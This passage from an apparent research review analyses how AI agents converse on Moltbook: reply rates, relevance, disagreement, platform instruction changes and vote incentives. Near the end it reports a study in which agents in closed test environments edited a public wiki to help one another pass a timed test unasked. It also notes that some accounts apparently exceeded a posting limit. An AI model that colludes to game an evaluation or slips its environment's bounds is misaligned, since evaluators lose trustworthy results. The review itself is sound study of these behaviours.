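The six Reddit communities in Eziz's sample are all technical. People often go to such forums for help and have a reason to return for the answer, so Reddit as a whole may be less conversational than this sample. Matching Reddit threads with Moltbook threads does not remove this problem, because every matched Reddit thread still comes from these six forums and few Moltbook threads had a match. Eziz also had to drop 1,570 Reddit comments that lacked a post identifier, leaving 9,878.

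A sample from 2026 may also contain text that language models wrote. To limit this, *Do Agents Repair When Challenged -- or Just Reply?* uses Reddit comments from 2018 to 2021. Because the number of comments loaded was capped, only the data from the philosophy community covers all four years, and the data from the other four communities stops in 2018 or 2019.

Di Ciocco and colleagues' 2008 Reddit baseline avoids model-written text, but Reddit was gaining users then, while Moltbook's activity fell after its second week. Many agents stopped posting within days, and an agent can't return to a thread if its owner has switched it off. The human reciprocity figures cited by Holtz (30–70%) and Li (20–30%) are even less comparable, because they come from earlier research on social networks and not from forum threads measured in the same way.

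A fair comparison would use forums with the same mix of topics at a similar stage of growth, and remove bots and floods from both by the same rules. People and agents would also need the same feed, the same notifications and similar opportunities to visit. Otherwise, a difference in replies could come from the software rather than from who is writing. None of these studies runs the cleanest test, which would randomly assign people and agents to separate copies of one forum.

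### What survives the corrections

Most of the corrections would make Moltbook look more conversational. The table shows the largest change that each could make.

| Correction | Measure | Published | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove token posts (Ayan) | Nested share | 6.6% | At most 7.9% |
| Remove the 3,504 largest threads (Ayan) | Nested share | 6.6% | At most 14.0% |
| Remove the four accounts (Li) | Nested share | 6.2% | At most 9.2% |
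| Remove exact copies (Holtz) | Reply incidence | 6.5% | At most 10.5% |
| Remove replies within 30 seconds (Eziz) | Reply incidence | 9.6% | 1.1% |

Even after both corrections, a smaller share of comments is nested in Ayan's Moltbook data than in Eziz's Reddit sample. Removing the token threads and the largest threads leaves 30.9% of Ayan's comments, of which at most 21% are nested, assuming that the two groups of threads do not overlap and contain no nested comments. In the Reddit sample, at least 36% of comments are nested, because 36.2% got a reply and each of those replies is itself a nested comment. The assumptions almost certainly make the Moltbook figure too high, although the Reddit figure comes from only six forums.

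The best evidence on depth comes from De Marzo and colleagues, who removed the floods and used only threads they could download in full. Agents do sometimes answer one another, since most of the larger threads contain some replies to replies, but the median maximum depth is still only 3. The shallowness is therefore real, as is the usual absence of a post's author from the thread. The share of comments that get a reply is much less certain. It could be anywhere from 1% to 21%, depending on which accounts and threads count as genuine.

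## What agents' replies say: relevance, questions and disagreement

Researchers have also analysed the text of Moltbook's comments, because reply counts and thread depth do not show their content. They find that many comments do not address the post above them and that few dispute it, but the shares depend heavily on how each study measured them.

### Relevance to the post

Shekkizhar and Earle (2026), in *Interaction Theater*, analysed 3.5 million comments from Moltbook's first three weeks. Their main test of relevance uses word overlap. They remove common words such as "the" from a comment and its post, then divide the number of distinct words that both texts contain by the number that appear in either. This ratio is called Jaccard similarity. They also calculate it for the same comment and ten randomly chosen posts, and subtract the average:

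specificity = overlap with own post − average overlap with ten random posts

A comment scores above zero only if it shares more vocabulary with its own post than with random posts. In a sample of about 50,000 comment-post pairs, 65% of comments did not score above zero. In 56% of pairs, the comment and the post shared no content words.

Ayan compared meaning instead of words and found that comments are closer to their own posts than chance would predict. The two results are compatible, since Shekkizhar and Earle found both in the same sample. To compare meaning, they used an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. By this measure, comments were on average modestly closer to their own post than to random posts.

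The average similarity between comments and their posts can be above chance even if most comments are irrelevant. Suppose any comment has a similarity of 0.1 to a random post. If 35 of 100 comments have a similarity of 0.5 to their own post, and the other 65 are irrelevant and have a similarity of 0.1, the average is 0.24, more than twice the chance level.

Embeddings can also detect a comment that discusses the post in different words. Of the comments that shared no content word with their post, 29% were still meaningfully closer to it than to random posts. These make up about 16% of all comments, leaving about 40% with no sign of relevance by either measure. That is a better estimate of the irrelevant share than 65%, but it could be too high or too low. A reply such as "No, that fails on Windows" may answer a post directly without repeating any of its words, and the typical comment is only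 22 tokens long. But a comment can also count as relevant just because it shares one word with the post, such as "agent".

The random baseline is also easy to beat. A comment about AI memory under a post about AI memory will be closer to that post than to a random one about cryptocurrency, even if it ignores everything the post claims. A harder test would compare the comment with other posts on the same topic. Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026), in *AI-human hybrid conversations*, ran such a test on simulated agents that had read a Reddit thread and had to add to it. On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1, the mix of topics in the agents' comments differed by 0.04 from the mix in people's comments on the same post and by 0.23 from the mix in comments on other posts in the same field. Language models can therefore respond to a specific discussion when they are shown it and asked to reply.

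Zerhoudi and colleagues also use word overlap, but without a random baseline. They report that direct comments share only 3.2% of their vocabulary with the post, and conclude that the comments are generic. But a short comment always scores low against a long post on this measure. If a post has 60 distinct words and a comment has 10, two of which come from the post, the Jaccard similarity is 2/68, or 2.9%, even though a fifth of the comment's words come from the post. The paper also reports 0.69% for what appears to be the same measure, so neither figure is strong evidence.

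Shekkizhar and Earle had a language model classify 2,000 Moltbook comments, and it labelled 28% as spam, 22% as off topic and 13% as substantive. The researchers deliberately took three quarters of the sample from comments with zero or negative specificity, so these shares do not describe Moltbook as a whole. The model labelled 43% of the high-specificity comments as substantive. A second model gave the same label to only two thirds of the 200 comments that both judged.

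*What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) classes 62.3% of 2.8 million comments as low in substance. This includes the 14.4% of comments that the researchers could not assign a topic, which are not necessarily empty. The other 47.9% are mostly social signalling, promotion or predictable filler. The top 1% of agents produced 76% of all posts and comments, but the researchers found the same kind of commenting across the wider population, so a few busy scripts do not fully explain it.

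Later comments in a thread also add fewer new words. In Shekkizhar and Earle's data, 32% of the words in the fifteenth comment had not appeared in earlier comments, and by the thirtieth the share was under 10%. They take this as a sign that agents repeat one another. Some of the decline would occur in any discussion, because later speakers reuse common words, so a comparison with human threads is needed.

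Replies to other comments are more relevant than comments on posts. Only 27% of replies shared no content word with the comment they answered, whereas 56% of direct comments shared none with the post. Comments are usually shorter than posts and offer fewer words to match, which strengthens this evidence. Part of the difference may come from who replies, since scripts that put advertisements under new posts are unlikely to answer individual comments. Still, the few exchanges that continue past the first layer of comments seem to contain more actual conversation than that layer does.

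### Statements and questions

Questions give other agents a reason to reply and their authors a reason to come back. In *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted questions among 231,080 non-spam posts from the first three weeks, treating any post with a question mark in its title as a question. There were 8.9 statements for every question in the first eleven days and 9.7 by the third week. In an earlier count of 28,683 posts, *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) found 11.4 statements per question.

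The question-mark rule is fairly accurate. When Chen and colleagues checked it against 220 posts they had classified by hand, 94% of the posts it flagged were questions, and it found 87% of the questions. Correcting for both errors raises the share of questions in the first period from 10.2% to about 11%, or roughly eight statements per question.

Both papers contrast these ratios with human learning forums, where questions outnumber statements. People go to those forums for help, whereas Moltbook is a general forum with many introductions and essays, so a general human forum would be a fairer comparison. The ratio also covers only post titles, so it does not measure how often agents ask questions in replies.

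Agents do respond to questions. In the first period, questions drew 41.1 comments on average and statements drew 30.7. Questions also drew more comments in the later periods, but by a smaller margin. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts with questions were 1.8 times as likely to get a response. The shortage therefore seems to be of agents that ask questions, and their instructions strongly influence whether they do.

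In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. Five of them used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and differed only in the file that describes the agent's personality. The researchers counted question marks per 100 sentences in posts and comments. The agent with the default file scored 7.8. One told to speak rarely and with certainty scored 0, and one told to be adversarial and debate scored 23.4.

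The model may matter too. Agents running on four other models scored between 0 and 2.6. However, they were told in their wake-up prompt to engage with the platform, while the default Gemini agent was told to follow its personality file, so the model was not the only difference. With just one agent per setting, small differences could also be due to chance. The gap between 0 and 23.4 is too large to dismiss as chance, and it closely matched the difference in instructions.

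Chakraborty and colleagues also found evidence that models do not inherently avoid questions. They placed AI agents in discussions with students about Thanksgiving, where an agent could respond after every two human comments. Agents without a persona included a question in 68% of their comments, and the students answered 31% of those agents' comments. The low share of questions on Moltbook therefore probably reflects the setting and the instructions more than the models' abilities.

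### Comments that ask the author to answer

Some comments ask the post's author directly for a reply. One on Moltbook reads, "If you are willing, reply with your update so we can compare outcomes." In *From Parasocial Scripts to Dyadic Persistence in Autonomous AI-Agent Communities*, Abolhasani, Firoozfar and colleagues (2026) tested whether post authors are more likely to return to threads that contain such requests. They used 4,434 threads of 5 to 150 comments from 15 communities where agents hold discussions.

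They labelled each thread in three ways. A keyword search flagged 76% of threads because it matched many ordinary phrases. A language model that read each post and up to twelve comments, with a few labelled examples as a guide, flagged 13%. The third method also used a language model but gave it similar threads in batches, so that it would apply the same standard to all of them, and flagged 16%.

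The researchers then compared threads with and without a request, adjusting for comment count, text length and community. They report odds ratios, where 1 means no difference between the two groups. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not.

| Outcome | Labels from single threads | Labels from batches |
|---|---|---|
| The author comments in the thread | 2.77 | 3.26 |
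| Two agents in the thread reply to each other | 3.61 | 3.28 |
| The author and a commenter have repeated exchanges | 2.82 | 2.23 |

An odds ratio of 3.26 means that the odds of an author returning were 3.26 times as high when there was a request, but the probability rises by a smaller factor. If 20% of authors returned when there was no request, the odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 3.26 gives odds of 0.815, or a 45% chance of return. The association is still strong, but it was absent for repeated exchanges when the researchers used the keyword labels (odds ratio 1.01). That would be expected if most of those labels were wrong.

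The study cannot show that asking for a reply makes a post's author return, because its labels describe whole threads and don't record the order of events. Suppose an author answers a first commenter, and a second commenter sees that the author is active and asks a question. The thread then contains both a request and an author who returned, although the author returned before the request. A good post could also both attract requests and have an attentive author. An agent is also more likely to return if its owner runs it continuously, whatever the commenters write.

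Abolhasani and colleagues acknowledge that the association may not be causal and that differences in post quality, the platform's ranking and the agents' prompts could explain it. When they shuffled the labels at random within each community, the association disappeared. That makes coincidence an unlikely explanation but does not rule out the others. Counting only requests that came before the author's first comment would improve the analysis. A stronger test would add requests to randomly chosen threads and compare how often authors came back to those threads and to the rest.

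### Support and conflict

An exchange can correct an error only if a participant objects to the error. Zerhoudi and colleagues used RoBERTa to look for objections. Other researchers had trained this language model to recognise how one message in an argument relates to another, using examples from public debates and social media.

One study found no argumentative relation in 64.55% of message pairs, support in 34.18%, rephrasing in 1.26% and conflict in 0.01%. The researchers also compared how a post's first comment relates to the post with how the next comment relates to the first. Rephrasing and unrelated messages were more common in the second pair, and the researchers conclude that discussions stall instead of developing.

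A comment can be relevant and still be labelled "no relation" if it neither supports nor attacks a claim, as when it thanks the author, asks for a detail or describes a similar experience. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe the pairs with this label as having no connection in content, but the classifier does not test for that. The result is similar to the 65% from the word-overlap study, but the measures differ and the similarity is a coincidence.

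The figure for conflict, one pair in 10,000, is almost certainly too low. *Do AI Agents Gossip?* found 24 challenges among 463 replies in its Moltbook threads, or about 5%. Two people checked a sample of these challenges and confirmed 70% and 73%. Posts that criticise someone probably attract more disagreement than most, but that is unlikely to explain a difference of several hundred times.

A more likely explanation is that the classifier misses disagreement between agents. People in debates often mark their objections clearly. An agent may praise a post, restate its argument and only then mention a case in which it fails, and a classifier trained on human debate could easily mistake this for support. Researchers could check this by labelling a few hundred Moltbook pairs by hand. They could also run the same classifier on Reddit threads to see how often it detects conflict between people.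 Zerhoudi and colleagues instead compare their result with earlier research on human disagreement, which used other methods.

Other evidence also suggests that agents object more often than 0.01% of the time. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, reports that they object when others break a community's norms, and that hostile early comments lead to more conflict in later replies. But agents rarely escalate a dispute. They usually stop replying, which the researchers call "cold-shouldering". Counts of objections miss agents that disagree and leave, so a lack of conflict does not necessarily mean that agents agree.

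Instructions also affect how much agents disagree. Wilson and colleagues counted phrases such as "I disagree", "however" and "but", and found 32.7 per 100 sentences from the adversarial agent, 10.8 from the default agent and 3.2 from the terse agent. A short text file can therefore make the same model far more or less argumentative, although these figures are not rates of objection, since "but" often has nothing to do with disagreement.

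### Challenges in gossip threads

*Do AI Agents Gossip?* offers the best comparison with people. Every thread in it starts with a judgement about someone absent, which gives the replies something definite to agree or disagree with. A language model labelled each reply as agreeing, challenging, adding something neutral, asking for more gossip, or being off topic. The researchers excluded replies by the post's author and looked at most at the first fifteen replies in each thread.

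Of the 61 Moltbook threads with at least one usable reply, 13 (21.3%) contained a challenge, compared with 110 of 169 (65.1%) on PTT, the Taiwanese bulletin board. The first reply usually agreed on both sites. When it agreed, 84% of the Moltbook threads had no later reply challenging the judgement, compared with 45% on PTT.

PTT threads are much longer, so they offer more chances for someone to object. To allow for this, the researchers cut every thread off after the same number of on-topic replies.

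| Replies included | Moltbook threads with a challenge | PTT threads with a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| First reply only | 6.6% | 26.0% |
| First 3 | 14.8% | 40.2% |
| First 5 | 19.7% | 49.1% |
| All labelled replies | 21.3% | 65.1% |

Challenges are less common in Moltbook threads than in PTT threads even at the first reply, so thread length alone does not explain the gap. Cutting threads off at the same point does not make their lengths fully equal, because many Moltbook threads end before the third reply. But the gap remains among threads with at least three on-topic replies, where 28% of Moltbook threads and 65% of PTT threads contained a challenge.

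The labels are a bigger concern than length. Two people checked 80 replies, and of the challenges the model had found on PTT, one accepted only 25% and the other 42%. These were far smaller shares than on Moltbook, so the model may have overcounted disagreement among people. After correcting for this in eight ways, the researchers could no longer show that an individual reply was more likely to be a challenge on PTT than on Moltbook. For whole threads, the best estimates were still that challenges occurred 1.5 to 3.6 times as often on PTT. The researchers describe this result as robust, but some of the uncertainty ranges include no difference, and the lowest reaches 0.7. The tests that control for depth use the original labels, so no test deals with both problems. Agents probably challenge one another less often than PTT's users do, but the gap may be much smaller than 21% against 65%.

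The two sites differ in topic and reply format as well as in who writes on them. Half of the PTT threads come from a board about relationships, while the Moltbook threads mostly judge other agents. PTT's replies carry a tag that marks approval, disapproval or neither, which may encourage people to take sides. The relationship board does not explain the gap, since 68% of PTT threads from other boards contained a challenge. PTT's age doesn't seem to matter much either, because the rate of challenges there was about the same in 2013 and 2023.

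### Tone, length and similarity

Chakraborty and colleagues compared four kinds of discussion. The first was 120 Reddit threads written by people. For the second and third, agents running on GPT-5.2 wrote new comments for the same posts, either with no persona or with one modelled on the age, gender and writing style of real Reddit users. The fourth was 485 Moltbook threads on similar subjects.

| Average | People on Reddit | Agents without personas | Agents with personas | Moltbook |
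|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per comment | 34 | 79 | 36 | 68 |
| Sentiment (−1 to 1) | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Toxicity (0 to 1) | 0.108 | 0.028 | 0.035 | 0.013 |
| Similarity between comments in a thread | 0.225 | 0.541 | 0.458 | 0.321 |

Moltbook's comments are the most positive and the least toxic. Some of the difference in sentiment may come from length, because the scoring program, VADER, adds up the positive and negative words in a text, so a long, mildly friendly comment can score higher than a short one. Length can't be the whole explanation, since agents with personas wrote comments about as long as people's and still scored higher. Length may also account for some of the increase in positive sentiment that Chen and colleagues found in Moltbook's comments over three weeks, because the average comment grew from 289 to 518 characters.

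Agents can disagree in a friendly tone, and a polite correction can score as positive. Chen and colleagues found that about a fifth of Moltbook's comments were negative, and that this share barely changed as the average tone became more positive. Those comments may be complaints about something else, so the share doesn't measure how often agents object to one another.

Lower similarity between comments is supposed to mean that a thread contains a wider range of ideas. Moltbook's similarity score falls between those of people and the simulated agents. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest that this is because Moltbook's agents run on many different models and choose their own subjects, whereas every simulated agent used the same model and had to discuss a given post. Irrelevant comments could produce the same result, because an advertisement in a discussion about memory lowers the average similarity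 without adding an idea to the discussion. In the gossip study, 48% of the replies on Moltbook were off topic, advertisements or deleted, compared with 5% on PTT. To distinguish a variety of ideas from irrelevance, researchers would need to remove the irrelevant comments before measuring similarity.

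## How platform instructions and rewards changed what agents did

Wilson and colleagues made one model terse or argumentative by editing the file that described its personality. Moltbook's operators could similarly try to change how agents behave across the whole site by editing its instruction files. Zerhoudi and colleagues worked out when those files changed and compared what agents did before and after each change.

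### Six changes in forty days

The Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages, holds 41 copies of Moltbook's instruction files from 30 January to 5 March 2026: 27 of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and two of rules.md, a later file that sets limits on agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared consecutive copies and found six changes. They then compared the seven days before each change with the seven days after it. The last change has only four days after it because their data end on 9 March.

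| Date | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | No visible effect |
| 5 February | Visits every 30 minutes instead of every four hours | Posts with a comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | Limits on agents in their first 24 hours | First-day actions fell 88% |
| 14 February | No crypto promotion in the "general" community | Crypto posts there fell 83% |
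| 25 February | A maths puzzle before a post becomes visible, and looser advice on following | Posts per day rose 160% |
| About 1 March | New checklist that puts replies first | Posts per day fell 48% |

Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that hard limits change agents' behaviour immediately, while advice has little effect until it becomes a step in the checklist that agents execute. If they are right, agents may not return to threads they started simply because the checklist has no step for doing so.

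These comparisons are much weaker than controlled experiments. Each change came within a week of another, so no comparison isolates the effect of a single change. Activity also rose and fell for other reasons. For example, crypto posts in the general community fell 83% after the ban, from 24,055 a day to 4,167, but their share of posts there fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%. All other posts in the community therefore fell by 79% over the same period, so most of the drop in crypto posts was part of a general decline.

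A written limit may also have no effect. The files set a limit of 100 comments a day from 31 January, but the four accounts that Ning Li identified wrote about 131,000 comments, apparently almost all on 5 February. Either Moltbook's server did not enforce the limit or those accounts found a way around it.

### The cap on new agents

From 8 February, rules.md limited each agent to three posts, 20 comments and one new community in its first 24 hours. The average newcomer took 32.91 actions on its first day before the change and 3.96 after it. Posts per newcomer barely changed, from 3.78 to 3.57. Subtracting posts from actions shows that comments fell from about 29 to 0.4. Zerhoudi and colleagues take this as proof that one rule changed the behaviour of every new agent overnight.

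The averages don't fit that account well. Newcomers still wrote 3.57 posts on average when the limit was three, so many of them must have exceeded it. Their average of 0.4 comments was far below the limit of 20. That limit could reduce the average from 29 to 0.4 by itself only if fewer than 2% of newcomers had been writing nearly all the comments, in which case it would have left most newcomers unaffected.

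A change in who was joining could also explain the drop. The number of newcomers rose from 24,478 in the week before the cap to 68,629 in the week after it, when many accounts that only mint tokens were joining. On 11 and 12 February, posts reached nearly 149,000 a day while comments fell below 10,000. The week before the cap had included the largest burst of comments in the dataset, 2.2 million in one day.

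Researchers could tell these explanations apart by counting how many newcomers stopped at exactly 20 comments. A cap that restrains agents should produce a cluster at 20, while an influx of minting accounts would add newcomers with no comments.

### The faster timer

After the timer changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, the share of posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, and the median wait for a first comment rose from 36 to 51 seconds. The shorter timer should have made exchanges up to eight times as fast, but Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that agents produced new posts faster than they could comment on them.

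Token posts offer another explanation. Only 8.2% of them drew a comment in Ayan's data, so a surge of token posts lowers the overall share even if agents treat ordinary posts exactly as before. The effect depends on how many of that week's posts were token posts. If p is their share and x is the share of ordinary posts that drew a comment, then

0.082p + x(1 − p) = 0.320.

| Token share of posts (p) | Ordinary posts with a comment (x) |
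|---|---|
| 41% | 48% |
| 63% | 72% |
| 71% | 90% |

The first row uses the share of crypto posts in the general community in the week before 14 February, and the second uses Ayan's share for the site over 61 days. If the share were 71%, ordinary posts would have drawn comments as often as before the change, and token posts would explain the entire fall. Token posts therefore explain between a quarter and all of the fall, and the timer's own effect remains unknown.

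It is also unclear how many agents switched to the faster timer. In the version Willison copied in January, each agent added the four-hour rule to its own checklist. Editing the text on Moltbook's server does not change the copies agents already made. Agents that joined in January may have kept visiting every four hours until an instruction or an owner made them update the rule.

Neither reported measure shows whether agents returned to their conversations sooner. To find out, researchers would need to follow individual agents before and after 5 February and check whether the time between visits shortened and whether the agents answered earlier threads more often.

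### A missing four-hour rhythm

Eziz looked for signs of the original timer in the comments. If most agents woke together every four hours, comments should arrive in waves. Eziz used the longest stretch of data without a gap, which covered 63.5 hours and 220,461 comments and ended on 4 February, the day before the timer changed.

The test places each comment on a clock face with a four-hour cycle. Each comment becomes an arrow of length 1 pointing to its time, and r is the length of the average arrow. If comments are spread evenly, the arrows cancel out and r is 0, while r is 1 if all comments arrive at the same point in the cycle.

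Eziz found an r of 0.031. With so many comments, chance would almost never produce a value that large, but the rhythm is very weak. If it rises and falls smoothly, the busiest moment in the cycle has only about 6% more comments than average. A separate search for repeating patterns of any length found no strong four-hour cycle. Some of the unevenness may not come from timers, because 63.5 hours is not a whole number of four-hour cycles and activity varied from day to day.

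Each agent could still have kept to a strict timer. Suppose 240 agents each visit every four hours, but their owners installed them at different times, so exactly one visits each minute. r is then 0, even though every agent is perfectly regular. Timers also drift. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and must wait at least four hours between visits may sometimes wake just too early and have to wait until the next wake-up, which shifts its place in the four-hour cycle.

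The result therefore rules out a strong shared rhythm but not individual timers. Staggered timers would also explain how a post can get its first comment so quickly. If 10,000 agents visit every four hours at random times, one arrives every 1.4 seconds on average, but the agent that wrote the post may not return for hours.

### The instruction to answer replies

The new checklist from about 1 March is the best test of whether instructions keep agents from returning to their own posts, because it was the first to tell them to return. The old heartbeat.md had eight steps, none of which told agents to check their posts for replies. The new version had four. It directed agents to a home page for software, which lists recent activity on their posts, and made replying to that activity the first priority. It also told them not to post "just because it's been a while" and to upvote anything they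 enjoyed.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Posts per day | 33,868 | 17,616 |
| Threads in which the author comments | 13.1% | 12.7% |
| Posts with an upvote | 62.5% | 60.9% |
| Comments with an upvote | 4.4% | 4.8% |

After the change, agents were no more likely to take part in threads they had started. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that the change needed more time to work. But an agent that fetches the checklist every 30 minutes would have run the new version almost 200 times in four days, and one on a four-hour timer would have run it 24 times. Those four days also include tens of thousands of threads, so a large, immediate jump should be visible.

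The dates are a bigger problem. Zerhoudi and colleagues estimate that the new checklist appeared around 1 March, but they split the data at 5 March, the date of the first archived copy. Up to four of the seven "before" days may therefore already have had the new instructions, which would hide part of any effect. Both figures are well above the average for the full 40 days, when authors took part in 8.6% of threads, so participation had already risen before 5 March. The new checklist may have contributed to that rise, or the mix of agents and posts may have changed. Daily figures would help show which explanation is right.

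The other results give only weak support to the idea that agents do whatever the checklist says. Upvoting became an explicit step, but the share of comments with an upvote rose by only 0.4 percentage points, and the share of posts with one fell. The number of posts fell by half, as the new instruction intended. However, daily posts had jumped from 12,176 to 31,629 after the change on 25 February, so part of the fall may be the end of that surge. Some accounts may also run on scripts that never read the checklist.

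Zerhoudi and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for why authors did not return to check replies. In one passage they call this a default of the model, because it persisted through all six changes. In another they blame the checklist, which had no step for checking replies, and call the problem fixable. The first argument doesn't work because five of the six changes did not include an instruction to return, so the authors' absence after those changes is no evidence about the model. Only the last change tests the question, and its result is unclear.

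A log published by ChatBotKit, a service for building AI agents, shows that the instruction can work. The agent's owner prompted it to read Moltbook's latest instructions, vote, take part and write posts, but did not mention replies. The agent opened its home page, read the comments on two of its posts and began to answer them. The log is a single undated example, so it doesn't show how often agents do this.

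Later data are consistent with an increase in replies but do not establish one. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia report a change in thread depth after the launch, but they do not say when it happened or link it to the checklist. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that the number of posts kept falling after February while the number of comments held fairly steady, so comments per post rose. An instruction to reply before posting would have this effect, but so would a decline in token posts. Their comparison with early Reddit pools all six months, so it cannot show a change after March.

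Both teams have published their data, so other researchers could calculate how often authors returned on each day from February on. Even a clear rise in March would leave some doubt about its cause, because the new checklist both showed agents the replies to their posts and told them to answer. Only experiments that vary notification alone, as some laboratory tests do, can separate the two effects.

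### What votes and karma reward

Moltbook's votes also work as rewards, because each agent has a karma score and the feed can rank posts by votes. In principle, agents could earn approval by giving good answers.

In the data from Zerhoudi and colleagues, the average post received 2.4 upvotes, about 19 times the average comment's 0.13. Bot floods exaggerate the difference, but even if half of all comments came from floods and received no votes, the rest would average only about 0.25. Votes therefore rewarded agents more for starting a new thread than for continuing an old one.

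Votes are only weakly related to the measured features of a post. Their correlation is 0.063 with word count, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in votes, and 0.317 with the number of comments, which accounts for about 10%. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that votes do not reflect quality. Length is a poor measure of quality, though, and a few posts with thousands of votes can distort correlations like these. A better test would have people rate a sample of posts without seeing the votes.

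Karma is even less related to how much an agent participates, with a correlation of 0.050 between karma and the number of posts and comments. The agent with the most karma had about 235,000 points but only four posts. No post in the dataset received more than 7,858 upvotes, so those four posts can account for at most about 31,000 of the agent's points. Zerhoudi and colleagues infer that such scores came from outside normal activity.

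An owner might still want karma, because 95.8% of posts by agents with more than 1,000 points drew comments, compared with 40.4% of all posts. Karma may help a post get noticed, or the same agents may attract both karma and comments for some other reason. These figures are not evidence that answering commenters is a good way to earn karma.

Agents were rarely penalized for poor contributions. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that downvotes made up only 0.31% of 13.5 million votes on posts. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the typical share on Reddit at 10–20%. An agent that makes a false claim, or ignores an objection to it, is therefore unlikely to lose any standing.

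Posts with long discussions also get fewer upvotes per comment than posts with short ones. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that upvotes grow roughly as the number of comments to the power 0.79. A post with ten times as many comments therefore has about six times as many upvotes, whereas on Reddit it would have about ten times as many. Their tests ruled out downvotes, the author's standing, contentious content and a ceiling on votes as explanations, and the cause is still unknown.

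### Whether feedback changes what agents post

In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) tested whether agents respond to votes by writing more of what earns them. They divided each agent's posts into consecutive groups of ten, picked out the three highest-scoring and three lowest-scoring posts in each group, and checked whether the next ten posts were more like the successful ones.

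For example, suppose an agent's three best-scoring posts are about debugging and its three worst are about poetry. If the agent learns from votes, its next ten posts should move towards debugging and away from poetry. To compare meaning, the researchers averaged the embeddings of the posts in each set. They then calculated

net progress = (increase in distance from the low-scoring posts) − (increase in distance from the high-scoring posts).

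Both increases compare the next ten posts with the current ten. If the agent moves 0.05 further from its poetry posts and 0.05 closer to its debugging posts, net progress is 0.05 − (−0.05) = 0.10. A positive result means the agent has moved towards what earned votes.

Agents' topics can also drift for reasons unrelated to votes, so the researchers shuffled the scores at random within each group and repeated the calculation. The real results centred on zero and almost completely overlapped with the shuffled ones. The same happened when they compared wording instead of meaning.

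Votes therefore had no detectable effect on what agents posted about, though the test may have missed a small effect. More than half of all posts on Moltbook received no upvotes, so many of the "low-scoring" posts probably had the same score as posts in the middle group. The test could include only agents with at least 20 posts, and some of the busiest accounts are scripts.

A vote does not train the model that wrote the post. It can influence the agent only if the scaffold shows the model the score, or if the owner notices the score and edits the agent's instructions. The result may mean that agents ignored their scores or that they never saw them.

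In a second test, the researchers compared the 20 posts an agent made before commenting on another agent's post with the 20 it made afterwards, to see whether the later ones were more similar to the post it had commented on. They found no increase in similarity when they used randomly chosen posts from the same day as a baseline. One comment is a weak influence, and an agent could learn from a discussion without changing its usual topics. Still, the finding is consistent with a site where most comments don't lead to further discussion.

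Both tests measure what agents post about, not whether they return to a thread. An agent could ignore votes when choosing a topic and still reply more often if the platform rewarded replies.

### Who pays for a second reply

Suppose agent B comments on agent A's post, A answers, and B replies again. B's owner pays for the model to read the thread and write that second reply. A gets a response, readers may get a better discussion, and Moltbook gets more activity. B's owner gets very little, since the average comment earns 0.13 upvotes and votes can't be spent on anything. Zerhoudi and colleagues write that the platform offers "no reward, no token, no functional motive for participation".

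Once B is awake and has loaded the thread, replying may take few tokens. Keeping enough history for B to continue the conversation takes more. OpenClaw estimates that 48 wake-ups a day use about 4.8 million tokens with full history and at most 240,000 with fresh sessions. An owner who wants to save money will choose fresh sessions, even though they make a sensible second reply less likely.

Some owners benefit from a longer exchange. An owner whose agent has asked for help with a bug may need several replies to solve it, and an owner promoting a product may want the agent to answer every potential customer. But an owner who only wants an agent to be seen on Moltbook gets most of that visibility from new posts and first comments.

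Eziz compares more replies with faster ones and concludes that, at the first week's rates, a platform should pay for more replies unless they cost over ten times as much per percentage point. This rule doesn't account for who pays. Moltbook can send more reminders at little cost to itself, while the agents' owners pay for the replies.

Token minting has much clearer incentives. The owner receives tokens for posting whether or not anyone replies, so the best strategy is to post and leave. Token posts continued despite the 14 February ban, and crypto posts rose from 15.1% to 53.1% of the general community in the week after 25 February. Many owners were evidently willing to run accounts for an explicit reward, even though the tokens' value was uncertain.

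Outside Moltbook, agents with a common goal helped one another. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied thousands of agents taking a timed test in June 2026. The agents discovered that they could edit a small public wiki from inside their closed test environments, and they used it to help one another pass, though nobody had asked them to cooperate. Each agent ran for about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards.

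These agents had a reason to read the wiki, because its notes could help them pass a test. That fits the incentive explanation but doesn't prove it, since there was no comparison group without a test. The researchers found that a simple rule, in which agents copy whatever is on the page in front of them, reproduces most of the group's structure, so the agents may have contributed because they saw others doing so. Leaving notes for later readers is different from returning to answer someone, but it does show that agents without any memory of their own can help one another as long as a shared page keeps the record.

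None of these studies varied the reward for a reply. An experiment could pay some randomly chosen owners for second replies and others the same amount for first comments, while giving all the agents the same feed and checklist. If only the first group's agents began holding longer conversations, the reward would be the likely cause. The payment would have to depend on the quality of the reply, because scripts could otherwise collect it with empty messages, much as they mint tokens now.

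## Laboratory tests of memory, notification and returning to a thread

In a laboratory, researchers can switch an agent's notifications and memory on and off separately, which nobody has done on Moltbook. Their results are easier to interpret if we distinguish two limits that are both called memory: how much text fits in the context window at once, and which records are kept from one session to the next.

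### Window size and surviving records

A typical Moltbook thread is far too short to fill a context window. Eziz measured an average of 6.43 comments in threads that had any, and the Moltbook comments that Chakraborty and colleagues sampled averaged 68 words:

6.43 × 68 ≈ 440 words,

or about 600 tokens. OpenClaw's documentation puts a heartbeat with full history at about 100,000 tokens, so agents with that setting already process more than 150 times as much text at once.

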